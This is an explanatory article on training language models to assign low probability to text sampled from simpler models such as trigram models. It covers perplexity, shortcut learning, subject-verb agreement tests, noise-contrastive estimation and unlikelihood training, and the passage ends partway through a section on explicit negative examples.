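# Training sequence models to unlearn samples from a simpler model of the same corpus

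## Language models, n-grams and misleading regularities

A sequence model assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols, and a language model is a sequence model of text. It learns from a large corpus by predicting each next word. Besides grammar and facts, it learns shallow regularities, such as which words usually follow which, and in some sentences these lead it to predict the wrong word. To counter this, researchers at Oracle Labs and Boston College proposed in 2020 to fit a deliberately simple model to the same corpus, generate text from it, and train the stronger model to assign that text low probability while still fitting the real text.

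### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, liken training to a guessing game. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. This process repeats for billions of tokens. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats.

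The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −log p, with the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

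Lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same book, with a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and a test text that runs "red" four times and then "blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 1.10 at every position and a perplexity of 3, the number of equally likely words. Another model gives "red" 0.8 and the other colours 0.1 each. Its loss is 0.22 on each "red" and 2.30 on "blue", which averages 0.64, for a perplexity of 1.89. The second model has a much lower perplexity despite its high loss on "blue", because "red" is so common. Misleading regularities survive in language models for much the same reason, since relying on a regularity that usually holds can lower the average loss even if it raises the loss on the exceptions.

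### A model made of counts

An n-gram model predicts each word from the previous n−1 words and ignores everything earlier. A bigram model (n=2) uses one previous word and a trigram model (n=3) uses two. Fitting a trigram model takes nothing but counting:

$$P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) = \frac{\text{count}(w_1 w_2 w_3)}{\text{count}(w_1 w_2)}$$

Suppose the corpus consists of "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The pair "I am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, so the model gives each of those continuations a probability of 1/2 and everything else zero. (Smoothing methods give unseen sequences a little probability too.)

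Predicting a word from only the one or two before it is crude, but even that little context helps a lot. Jurafsky and Martin fitted n-gram models to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million more. They report a perplexity of 962 for a model that used only word frequencies, 170 with one previous word as context, and 109 with two.

A trigram model generates a sentence one word at a time. It draws the first word in proportion to how often that word opens a sentence in the corpus, the second in proportion to how often it follows the first at the start of a sentence, and each later word in proportion to how often it follows the previous two. The sentence is complete when the model draws an end-of-sentence marker. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (Wick, Silverstein and colleagues, 2020) includes samples from a trigram model of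 the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text. One sample, "he visits the same time", is not ordinary English as a whole, although each run of three words in it is.

Longer windows make the samples more coherent up to a point, but if the window is too long for the corpus, the model reproduces text from it. In Shakespeare's works, the words "It cannot be" have only six different continuations, and a 4-gram model of those works produced "It cannot be but so", a line from *King John*. Such copying is a problem if the samples are meant to serve as examples of bad text, because the copied sentences are good.

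### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned position and ignored shape. Both predicted the label in the training pictures, so there was no way to tell from the data which one the researchers intended.

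A shortcut is a regularity that predicts well on the training data but gives wrong answers where its predictions differ from those of the intended rule. Test data from the same source cannot expose the shortcut, because both give the same predictions on that data.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large image collections still show most cows on grass, so grass remains a good predictor of "cow". *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this kind of skew. If "amazing" is equally common in favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and the collector discards a fraction r of the unfavourable reviews that contain it, then the favourable share of the remaining reviews with "amazing" is 1/(2−r), or two thirds when r is one half. This share does not depend on the number of reviews, so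 a larger collection only makes the estimate of the skew more exact.

Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious, since a competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic review. They grant that the word is useful if the goal is only to sort film reviews. This point matters more for language models, because which words follow which is a real property of English, and a model that ignored it would be a poor model of English. Such statistics are a shortcut only if one wants the model to follow some rule instead. Researchers in this area have most often used subject-verb agreement as that rule.

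### "The keys to the cabinet are"

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the example "the keys to the cabinet", where the verb that follows must agree with "keys". The singular noun "cabinet" comes between the subject and the verb. A noun in that position whose number differs from the subject's is called an attractor.

Suppose "the cabinet" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "is" 60 times and "are" 3 times (these counts are invented). A trigram model gives "is" a probability of 0.06 after "the cabinet" and "are" a probability of 0.003. After "the keys to the cabinet", it favours the wrong verb by twenty to one, because "keys" lies outside its window. A 5-gram model's window would include "keys", but not if the phrase between subject and verb were longer. As Linzen and colleagues note, any number of words can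 separate subject and verb, so no fixed n is enough.

A stronger model can see the whole sentence, yet the loss rewards it for the same preference. At the 63 places where one of the two verbs follows "the cabinet", a model that splits its probability evenly between them has an average loss of 0.69 on the choice of verb. Learning the local proportions, 60 to 3, lowers the loss to 0.19, and learning to find the subject can lower it to nearly zero. The two-word regularity alone therefore removes 0.50 of the 0.69, and three quarters of the remaining loss comes from three sentences. Next-token training does not rule out the correct rule, which a perfect predictor would use, but the reward for moving from the shortcut to that rule is small and comes mostly from rare cases.

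The invented proportions are close to the real ones. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 95% of subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have no attractor between them, and only 0.25% have three or more. In the data of Linzen and colleagues, 68% of subjects are singular, which favours singular verbs still further.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a related complaint in a talk at MIT in May 2017. Wick and colleagues quote him as saying that "John and Mary is in the room" is more likely than the grammatical sentence with "are". They explain that "is" is more common than "are", and "is in" more common than "are in". More text of the same kind would not change this. The remark is about frequencies in text, and whether a given network ranks the two sentences in that order would have to be tested. Wick and colleagues add that a longer memory can hurt as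 well as help, because a neural network can learn misleading regularities of any length, while an n-gram model can learn only those that fit in its window.

### Two tests of agreement

Overall perplexity reveals little about whether a model has learned syntax, so researchers test agreement directly. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) observes that most sentences are grammatically simple and most words are predictable from their neighbours, so perplexity mainly reflects knowledge of meaning and common word combinations. The paper cites a comparison in which one model had somewhat better perplexity than another but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences.

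Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million problems from Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, and kept 90% for testing so that rare constructions were well represented. To test a language model, they gave it the sentence up to the verb and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the verb than to the other form. They then sorted the results by the number of attractors, such as "vase" and "door" in "The roses in the vase by the door are red."

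Their language model was a small LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward. It erred on only 6.78% of all problems, but on the hardest ones it did worse than chance. A model that lacked the rule would be right about half the time, so one that does worse is following a misleading pattern. Agreement with a nearby noun would be such a pattern. A far larger LSTM from Google, with about a billion parameters, still erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor.

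Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to teach agreement, but later results weaken that conclusion. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2019 test in which BERT, an early transformer (the type of network behind today's large models), was nearly perfect even with several attractors. The comparison is not exact because BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Still, the agreement test is now more useful for studying how a training method changes a model than for finding the limits of strong models.

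Wick and colleagues use the same sentences but compare the probabilities of the two complete sentences, because the verb also affects how probable the later words are. Their test set contains few of the hardest sentences. It has 1,146,256 sentences with no attractor, 51,714 with one, 546 with four and 161 with five, so at five attractors a difference of one percentage point is fewer than two sentences.

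Marvin and Linzen avoided that scarcity by building their sentences from templates. Each template lists the words that can fill each slot, and a program writes out every combination, producing about 350,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ only in grammaticality, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles" and the same sentence with "smile". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and random guessing would score 50%. Besides subject-verb agreement, the pairs cover reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and words such as "ever" that normally need a negation.

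A 5-gram model scored 79% on the simplest agreement pairs but 50% on agreement across a phrase or clause, which is evidence that local word statistics do not solve the longer-distance cases. An LSTM scored 94% on the simplest pairs but only 57% across a prepositional phrase, where people scored 85%. In other templates, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", the verb "love" agrees with the noun right beside it, and "farmer" is the distraction. A training method that weakens local regularities could reduce accuracy on these. The pairs with "ever" are harder to interpret because the two sentences in each pair also differ in how common their words are. The 5-gram model got only 6% of the simple ones right, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students".

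### Using a simple model as a counterexample

One way to weaken a shortcut is to train more on the cases where it fails. When Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict the verb's number using only sentences with a noun between subject and verb, errors with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%. But one has to know in advance where the shortcut fails and be able to find such sentences. Wick and colleagues start from the observation that it is often easier to specify a wrong model than a right one. Their method has four steps:

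1. Fit a simple model, such as a trigram model, to the real corpus. The corpus is the positive data and the simple model is the negative model.
2. Sample text from the negative model. These samples are the negative data.
3. Train the stronger model, here called the main model, to lower the probability of the negative data.
4. In the same training run, train the main model on the positive data as usual, to raise their probability.

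The main model can make "he visits the same time" improbable by learning that its words fit together only over short spans, which is the kind of longer-range knowledge that agreement requires. But it can also lower the probability of "the same time" everywhere, including in real text, and so get worse at ordinary English. Training on the positive data counteracts this, because the phrase is common there. The method helps when the model learns mostly the longer-range knowledge, and how often that happens may depend on the negative model, the main model and the weight given to the negative data.

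## 2001 to 2012: Telling real sentences from trigram-generated ones

Training on counterexamples requires bad sentences, and an ordinary corpus contains hardly any. Some applications produce them as a by-product. A speech recogniser, for example, proposes many transcriptions of the same recording, and all but the correct one can serve as bad sentences. A general-purpose language model has no such source. Around 2000, researchers began to use text generated by a trigram model instead, first to find out what the trigram model failed to capture and later to train classifiers.

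### Scoring whole sentences

An n-gram model computes the probability of a sentence one word at a time. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, objected that this makes some properties of sentences awkward to express, including agreement in person and number, length, and whether the sentence can be parsed. The alternative, which Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu (2001) set out in *Whole-sentence exponential language models*, is to start from an existing model and correct its probability for the sentence as a whole:

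$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(s)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(s)\Big)$$

P₀ is the existing model, typically a trigram model. Each feature f is a property of the sentence that a program can compute, λ is its weight, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training sets the weights so that each feature is as common under the model as it is in real text.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of a trigram model's sentences have no verb, but only 2% of real sentences do. With this one feature, the corrected model multiplies the probability of every verbless sentence by 0.2 and that of every other sentence by about 1.09. If verbless sentences were equally common in both kinds of text, the feature's weight would be zero and it would change nothing.

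Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, generated an artificial corpus from a trigram model to find features worth adding. They ran a shallow parser, which divides sentences into phrases, over this corpus and the real one, and kept the features whose frequencies differed significantly. On Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, they found 6,798 such features, but these improved perplexity and speech recognition only slightly. Training is also difficult because it requires sampling sentences from the model, and a rare feature takes many samples to measure. Rosenfeld called this the bottleneck of the approach. Agreement errors across an attractor are rare, so they too would take many samples to measure.

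### Fake sentences from the British National Corpus

In *A Discriminative Language Model with Pseudo-Negative Samples*, Okanohara and Tsujii (2007) used trigram-generated sentences to train a classifier directly. They called these sentences "pseudo-negative" because nobody had checked that they were wrong, and a trigram model sometimes produces a good sentence by chance.

They divided the British National Corpus into three parts, fitted an n-gram model to the first, and sampled fake sentences from the model. They then trained a classifier to tell these fakes from the real sentences in the second part, and tested it on the third part mixed with new fakes. One of their trigram samples ends with "elements of decoration of this peanut-shaped to priorities tasks across both target countries".

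Three people labeled a set of sentences as correct or incorrect, as a check that the fakes were bad. A native English speaker accepted every real sentence and rejected all but one of the fakes, averaging 25 seconds per sentence. Two non-native speakers scored only 67% and 70%.

Okanohara and Tsujii also ran two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to see whether they would fail on the fake sentences. The parsers handled every sentence except one, which was real. The paper's conclusion that syntax cannot separate the two kinds of text is too strong, because parsers designed for real-world text will find some structure in almost any string of words, so a successful parse is weak evidence of grammaticality. Later work, described below, got much better results by measuring how probable the structure was.

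The classifiers' accuracy depended heavily on whether they could combine features:

| Features | Linear classifier | Third-order polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Word trigrams | 51.28% | 73.65% |
| Part-of-speech trigrams | 52.64% | 66.58% |
| Class bigrams, fewer classes | 51.79% | 67.11% |
| Class bigrams, more classes | 54.45% | 74.11% |

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that occur in the sentence. A third-order polynomial kernel lets the classifier also weigh combinations of up to three features, wherever they occur in the sentence. The class features come from a program that cuts sentences into chunks and groups similar chunks into classes. The best set of class features matched word trigrams with about 200,000 features instead of 15.8 million. With word trigrams, however, combining features increased training time from two minutes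 to about five and a half hours.

### Why the trigram counts cancel

The linear classifier on word trigrams did barely better than guessing because the fake sentences came from a trigram model, which reproduces each trigram about as often as it occurs in the real text. In the invented corpus from earlier, "is" follows "the cabinet" 60 times and "are" follows it 3 times. If a trigram model fitted to that corpus generates the same amount of text, the new text will have "the cabinet is" about 60 times and "the cabinet are" about 3 times.

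A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of such counts, so its average on real text differs from its average on fakes by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{real}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{fake}}\big)$$

where w is the weight of a feature and the barred terms are its average counts per sentence. If all the averages match, the sum is zero whatever the weights are.

Training therefore cannot achieve a lower average loss than a classifier with all its weights at zero. Okanohara and Tsujii used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), where y is 1 for a real sentence and −1 for a fake. This loss is never smaller than 1 − y·score, which averages exactly 1 when there are equal numbers of real and fake sentences and the feature averages match. All-zero weights already give an average loss of 1. In practice the match is only approximate, partly because smoothing changes the trigram model's probabilities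 and partly because the real sentences came from a different part of the corpus, so accuracy can be slightly above 50%.

Combinations of trigrams can help distinguish real sentences from fake ones even when the individual trigrams cannot. After "the keys to the cabinet", a trigram model still produces "is" twenty times as often as "are", while careful writers nearly always use "are". A sentence containing both "the keys to" and "the cabinet is" is therefore more likely to be fake, although each phrase alone is as common in real text as in fake text. A classifier that can consider the two phrases together can learn something about subject-verb agreement.

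Negative data is sampled from a model fitted to the corpus mainly so that the classifier has to learn more than local statistics. If the fakes were randomly shuffled words, a classifier could spot them from unusual word pairs, and it would learn only the local statistics that a language model acquires anyway. Those statistics alone can't separate real sentences from a fitted trigram model's samples, so only patterns that span more than three words can help. These patterns include agreement but also four-word stock phrases, so telling the fakes from real sentences is not purely a test of grammar.

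Okanohara and Tsujii acknowledged that the classifier might miss wrong sentences of a kind that the n-gram model would not generate. They suggested that the n-gram model could filter these out, because it gives them low probability. A single model that does both jobs has to learn local statistics from real text and the rest from comparing real text with the n-gram model's samples.

### The classifier as a ratio of probabilities

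Suppose real and fake sentences are equally numerous, and write p_d(s) for the probability of a sentence in real text and p_n(s) for its probability under the trigram model. The best possible classifier then gives the sentence a probability of p_d(s) / (p_d(s) + p_n(s)) of being real. The logarithm of its odds is the log ratio of the two distributions, which splits into one term per word:

$$\log\frac{p_d(s)}{p_n(s)} = \sum_i \log\frac{p_d(w_i \mid \text{all earlier words})}{p_n(w_i \mid \text{previous two words})}$$

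A term is zero wherever the trigram model gives the word its true probability. Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" the true probability of "are" is 0.1 and that of "is" is 0.001, while the trigram model gives them 0.003 and 0.06. Then "are" would add 3.5 to the log ratio, and "is" would subtract 4.1. The ideal classifier therefore measures the trigram model's errors, and multiplying the trigram model's probability for a sentence by the ratio would give the sentence's true probability.

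Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used this relation to train probability models. Instead of training a separate classifier, they built one from the model they wanted to fit. If p_m is the model's probability and there are ν noise samples for each real one, the classifier's probability that a sample x is real is

$$h(x) = \frac{p_m(x)}{p_m(x) + \nu\,p_n(x)}$$

Noise-contrastive estimation trains a model by training a classifier to tell data from noise. It was designed to avoid computing constants like the Z in the whole-sentence model, which is a sum over every possible sentence. It learns such a constant as another parameter instead.

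Samples from the noise distribution push the model's probability down, and real data push it up. Differentiating the objective with respect to log p_m(x) gives the net push on x:

$$\frac{\nu\,p_n(x)\,\big(p_d(x) - p_m(x)\big)}{p_m(x) + \nu\,p_n(x)}$$

On balance, training raises a sentence's probability under the model if it is below the true probability, lowers it if it is above, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a good sentence therefore keeps its proper probability even if the trigram model also generates it. The unlikelihood loss of 2019 penalises the samples without reference to p_n, so it has no built-in mechanism to stop lowering a sentence's probability once it reaches the true value.

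In the longer paper *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that the method recovers the true distribution if the noise gives some probability to everything that occurs in the data. A trigram model without smoothing fails this condition. They also advised choosing noise that is easy to sample, has a known probability and resembles the data, because very different noise is too easy to tell from the data for the model to learn much.

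In *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, Goodfellow (2014) says that models trained against overly simple noise often fit the data badly, and quotes an earlier suggestion by Gutmann and Hyvärinen to fit a preliminary model to the data and use that as the noise. A smoothed trigram model suits this advice well. *Learning a Word-Level Language Model with Sentence-Level Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) found that more realistic fake sentences can be harder to use as noise, because the algorithms that select them do not directly give the probability of selecting each one.

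The noise does not always have to resemble the data closely, though. Gutmann and Hyvärinen showed that the choice of noise matters less as the number of noise samples grows. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) reports that noise drawn from single-word frequencies was enough to train neural language models as good as conventionally trained ones, in less than a tenth of the time. According to *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022), the best noise for estimation differs from the data distribution, and the best mix is generally not half noise and half data. These results concern how quickly and accurately a model can learn a distribution, so they do not show which noise is best for weakening a shortcut.

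### Putting the classifier back into the model

If a classifier can recognise a language model's mistakes, it can also be used to correct them. Sandbank (2008), in *Refining Generative Language Models using Discriminative Learning*, did this repeatedly, using a small corpus called ATIS. It consists of questions about air travel, and its vocabulary came to only 603 words after Sandbank had replaced the rare ones with a placeholder. He started from a smoothed trigram model fitted to 11,000 sentences and repeated these steps:

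1. Sample fake sentences from the current model.
2. Train a classifier with a third-order polynomial kernel to tell them from real sentences.
3. Add the classifier to the model as a filter. The filter rejects a sentence that the classifier labels as fake with a fixed probability, chosen to give the lowest perplexity on real sentences set aside for this purpose.
4. Sample from the new model by drawing a sentence from the original trigram model and passing it through all the filters so far. If any filter rejects the sentence, start again with another.

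Rejection lowers the probability of sentences labelled fake and raises that of the others. If a classifier labels 70% of the trigram model's sentences as fake and the filter rejects half of those, 65% of all sentences remain. The probability of a sentence labelled fake is then multiplied by 0.5/0.65, or 0.77, and that of any other sentence by 1/0.65, or 1.54. Sandbank showed that the resulting distribution always has the form of the whole-sentence model, with the classifiers as its features. Each classifier's weight is the logarithm of the probability that a sentence it labels as fake is kept.

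The first classifier had an accuracy of 68%. He stopped after the 21st, which was just over 50% accurate, hardly better than chance. Perplexity on the test sentences fell from 10.18 to 9.02, a reduction of 11.4%. By the rule of thumb in Rosenfeld's survey, a 5% reduction usually makes no practical difference, and one of 10% to 20% is noteworthy.

The samples also improved. Sandbank gave 200 sentences from each model to a proficient non-native English speaker, who judged 43% of the trigram model's sentences grammatical and 66% of the final model's. For example, the trigram model produced "what type of airplane is have an early morning", and the final model produced "what kind of aircraft will i be flying on". The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from one person's judgement, and the non-native speakers in Okanohara and Tsujii's study had found a similar task difficult.

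A third of the final model's sentences were still ungrammatical, even though the last classifier could barely tell them from real ones. Near-chance accuracy therefore meant only that this type of classifier could detect almost no remaining differences using the features Sandbank gave it, which were counts of single words, word pairs and word triples. He suggested adding grammatical features and longer-range n-grams.

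Drawing new fakes from the improved model, as Sandbank did and researchers later did with large language models, does not in itself give training a different goal. Goodfellow considered noise-contrastive estimation in which a fresh copy of the model serves as the noise at every training step, and showed that the expected update is half that of ordinary maximum-likelihood training. A larger step size compensates for the halving, so training leads to the same result. Sandbank's loop is not identical, but he too derived each new classifier as a step towards giving the real corpus a higher probability. His gain came from classifiers that could represent combinations of words that a trigram model cannot.

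The filters were also slow to use, because every sampled sentence had to go through up to 21 slow classifiers. Sandbank warned that the more the model differed from the original trigram model, the more sentences it would reject before accepting one.

### Fakes as a test

*Large-Scale Syntactic Language Modeling with Treelets* (Pauls and Klein, 2012) used pseudo-negative sentences to test language models that had learned only from real text. Pauls and Klein's model predicts each part of a sentence from nearby pieces of its parse tree, called treelets, and also uses the previous two words to predict each word. They tested it on 3,000 real news sentences and 3,000 trigram-generated ones. To score a sentence, they took its log probability, subtracted the log probability it would have from word frequencies alone, and divided by its length. The subtraction keeps a sentence from scoring low just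 because it contains rare words. Sentences that scored above a threshold counted as real.

With the smaller of two training sets, the treelet model classified 88.9% of the sentences correctly, compared with 67.9% for a 5-gram model. Even a plain probabilistic grammar, which learns only how often each type of phrase splits into particular parts, reached 81.5%. Syntax can therefore separate trigram fakes from real sentences after all, if the classifier uses the probability of the parse.

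Removing the previous two words from the treelet model's context raised its accuracy slightly, to 89.8%. Pauls and Klein attribute this to the fakes being mostly coherent at the trigram level. A model that conditions on the last two words assigns the fakes higher probability because of that coherence, which also explains the 5-gram model's poor score. This is the same cancelling of trigram counts, but in models that had never trained on fakes.

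When Pauls and Klein increased the training data to about 1.3 billion tokens, the 5-gram model's accuracy rose to 87.5%, while the treelet model without the previous words reached 94.1%. Much of what distinguishes trigram fakes from real sentences must therefore lie within five words. A main model trained to make such fakes improbable could do much of this by learning slightly longer word sequences, without learning the agreement rule.

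Recognising trigram fakes is also easier than recognising a single mistake. Pauls and Klein tested the same models on news sentences in which a program had deleted, inserted or misspelled one word. Classifying each sentence by itself, the best model got only 66.2% right, although some of the altered sentences may still have been grammatical. Given both a sentence and its altered version, the 5-gram model picked the original 93.5% of the time and the full treelet model 94.5%. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of the variation in topic and vocabulary. With so much training data, word sequences alone were nearly as good as syntax at finding this kind of error.

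## 2019 and early 2020: A loss that lowers the probability of chosen tokens

Sandbank's classifiers could correct a language model only by rejecting finished sentences, which was slow. Training a neural language model can directly change the probability of individual tokens. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of tokens the researcher chooses, while the ordinary loss raises the probability of real text. The unlikelihood loss was meant to stop models from repeating themselves, but its formula is not specific to repetition. Within a year, other researchers had applied it to agreement errors, and in October 2020 Wick and colleagues applied it to samples from a trigram model.

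### Models that repeat themselves

Greedy search, the simplest way to generate text, appends the most probable token every time. Neural models that use it tend to fall into loops. Given the start of a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, the baseline model of Welleck and colleagues listed Spanish and Italian a few times and then kept repeating "Portuguese". They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicate an earlier one. Repetition was 44.2% for the baseline and 0.6% for text written by people.

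Many programs avoid loops by drawing tokens at random. Welleck and colleagues objected that this doesn't change the model's probabilities, and they blamed the training objective for making repeats and common words too probable. Even when they supplied real text as the context, so that no loop could build up, the model's top choice was a word from the recent context 62.7% of the time, while only 48.7% of the actual next words were such repeats. The comparison may overstate the fault, since even a perfect model's top choice would be a common word more often than the actual next word is.

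### Choosing the tokens to penalise

At each position in the text, the loss is

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

where x_t is the real next token, C_t is the set of tokens to penalise at that position, and α is the negative weight. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is zero if the model gives the penalised tokens no probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches 1.

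The follow-up paper *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes the token-level version, in which C_t contains every earlier token of the text except the real next one. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the loss penalises "the", "keys", "to" and "cabinet" when the model predicts "are". This rule needs no labelling, but it is crude because real text often repeats words. It also penalises repetition only after real text, whereas loops arise when the model continues its own output.

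The sequence-level version therefore uses text that the model has generated:

1. Take 50 tokens of real text and let the model continue them greedily for 100 tokens.
2. Mark every generated token that belongs to an n-gram which has already occurred.
3. Apply the unlikelihood term to the marked tokens.

Positions in generated text have no real next token, so the loss there omits the ordinary term. About half of the updates instead use real text, with the token-level or ordinary loss, to keep the model fitted to real text. Generating text during training is slow, but 1,500 updates were enough for a model that had already trained for up to 150,000.

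### Less repetition, at some cost

Welleck and colleagues tested both versions on a 16-layer transformer trained on over 100 million words of Wikipedia. With greedy search, the results were:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |

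The token-level loss raised perplexity by 5%, and the sequence-level loss alone did not raise it. The harm to perplexity was greater in a second experiment with GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on web text. Sequence-level fine-tuning cut the model's repetition from 50.6% to 4.2% and its perplexity on Wikipedia from 20.75 to 18.49, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered perplexity further, to 15.82, and left repetition at 46.0%.

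Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both versions of the loss to the baseline in 41 of 50 comparisons. When the baseline used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, they preferred the trained model in 47 of 80, a margin that could be due to chance. Other language researchers preferred it to the baseline with nucleus sampling in 30 of 36.

In one variant, which needed no definition of repetition, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens that the model generated. Repetition on their validation text fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, probably because the generated text was so repetitive that a random sample included many repeated tokens. When they penalised 90% of the tokens, repetition under greedy decoding was 43.4%, no better than before, and perplexity rose from 24.59 to 26.52.

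*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) later applied the loss to chatbots that copied too much from the conversation or overused common words. To reduce contradictions, it applied the loss to a collection of replies that a model should not give. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used the loss against repetition when training a small Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems. The share of answers that reached the length limit, often because of loops, fell from 7.55% to 2.92%, but accuracy rose by less than a point.

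### How hard the loss pushes

The strength of the loss on a given token depends on how probable the token already is. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Let k be the penalised token and p its probability. The unlikelihood loss −log(1−p) changes with p at the rate 1/(1−p). The probability p changes with the token's own logit at the rate p(1−p), and with the logit of any other token j at the rate −p·p_j. Multiplying these rates gives the gradient:

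$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot(-p\,p_j) = -\,p_j\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it pushes the penalised token's logit down with strength p and every other token's logit up in proportion to that token's own current probability. The upward pushes add up to p, because the other probabilities sum to 1−p.

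If the penalised token has a probability of 0.01, the downward push on it is 0.01, and a token with half of the remaining probability gets an upward push of 0.005. At a probability of 0.9, the pushes are 0.9 and 0.45, ninety times as strong. The loss therefore has almost no effect on a token that is already improbable. The ordinary loss pushes harder on the real next token when that token is improbable, because its push is 1−p, which is 0.99 at a probability of 0.01 and 0.1 at 0.9.

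*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) shows the fading in practice. Zhang trained a model to translate sentences into a formal notation for their meaning, and used an unlikelihood loss to penalise next tokens that would break the notation's rules. With 600 training examples, ordinary training alone reduced the total probability of such tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of the run, which left little for the unlikelihood loss to reduce. After a tenth of the run, the model trained with that loss was 3.6 to 11.0 points ahead of the model trained without it, depending on the amount of training data. By the end, its lead with 600 examples averaged 0.74 points over five runs, with single runs ranging from 4.15 points worse to 5.01 points better.

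The strong push on confident tokens causes a different problem. In a text that is bad as a whole, the tokens the model is surest of are often harmless punctuation or ordinary grammatical words. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Negative Self-Distillation*, where they trained models to avoid careless reasoning. They penalised a token only if an instruction to reason badly made it more probable. They also replaced the loss with 1/(2−p), whose push on the token's logit is p(1−p)/(2−p)². This push peaks at 0.125 when p is two thirds and falls to 0.07 when p is 0.9. *Pivot-SD* (2026) likewise applies the unlikelihood loss only at selected tokens of a wrong answer, because the rest may contain valid steps.

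The loss also does not indicate which token should have come instead. Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.06 and "are" 0.003. Penalising "is" raises the probability of "are" by only 0.0002, and raises that of every other word more probable than "are" by a larger amount, whether or not the word fits. Later work found that this redistribution has side effects.

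### Negatives made by hand-written rules

Agreement errors, unlike loops, have a known correct word. Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, used this to compare four ways of training on mistakes. For every present-tense verb in the training text, a program created a wrong word by switching the verb's number, such as "are" for "is" in "An industrial park with several companies is located". It did the same for reflexive pronouns, switching between "themselves" and "himself" or "herself".

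The model was a three-layer LSTM trained on 80 million tokens of Wikipedia. Noji and Takamura trained it five times from different random starting points for each of these losses, which they added to the ordinary one:

- *Binary classification* trains the model to predict whether the coming verb or pronoun is singular or plural. It does not use the wrong word.
- *Unlikelihood* penalises the wrong word, as above.
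- *Sentence-level margin* compares the log probability of the real sentence with that of the same sentence containing the wrong word, and penalises the model if the difference is below a set margin.
- *Token-level margin* does the same with the two words alone.

If x is the right word, x* the wrong one and δ the margin, the token-level margin loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - (\log p(x) - \log p(x^*))\big)$$

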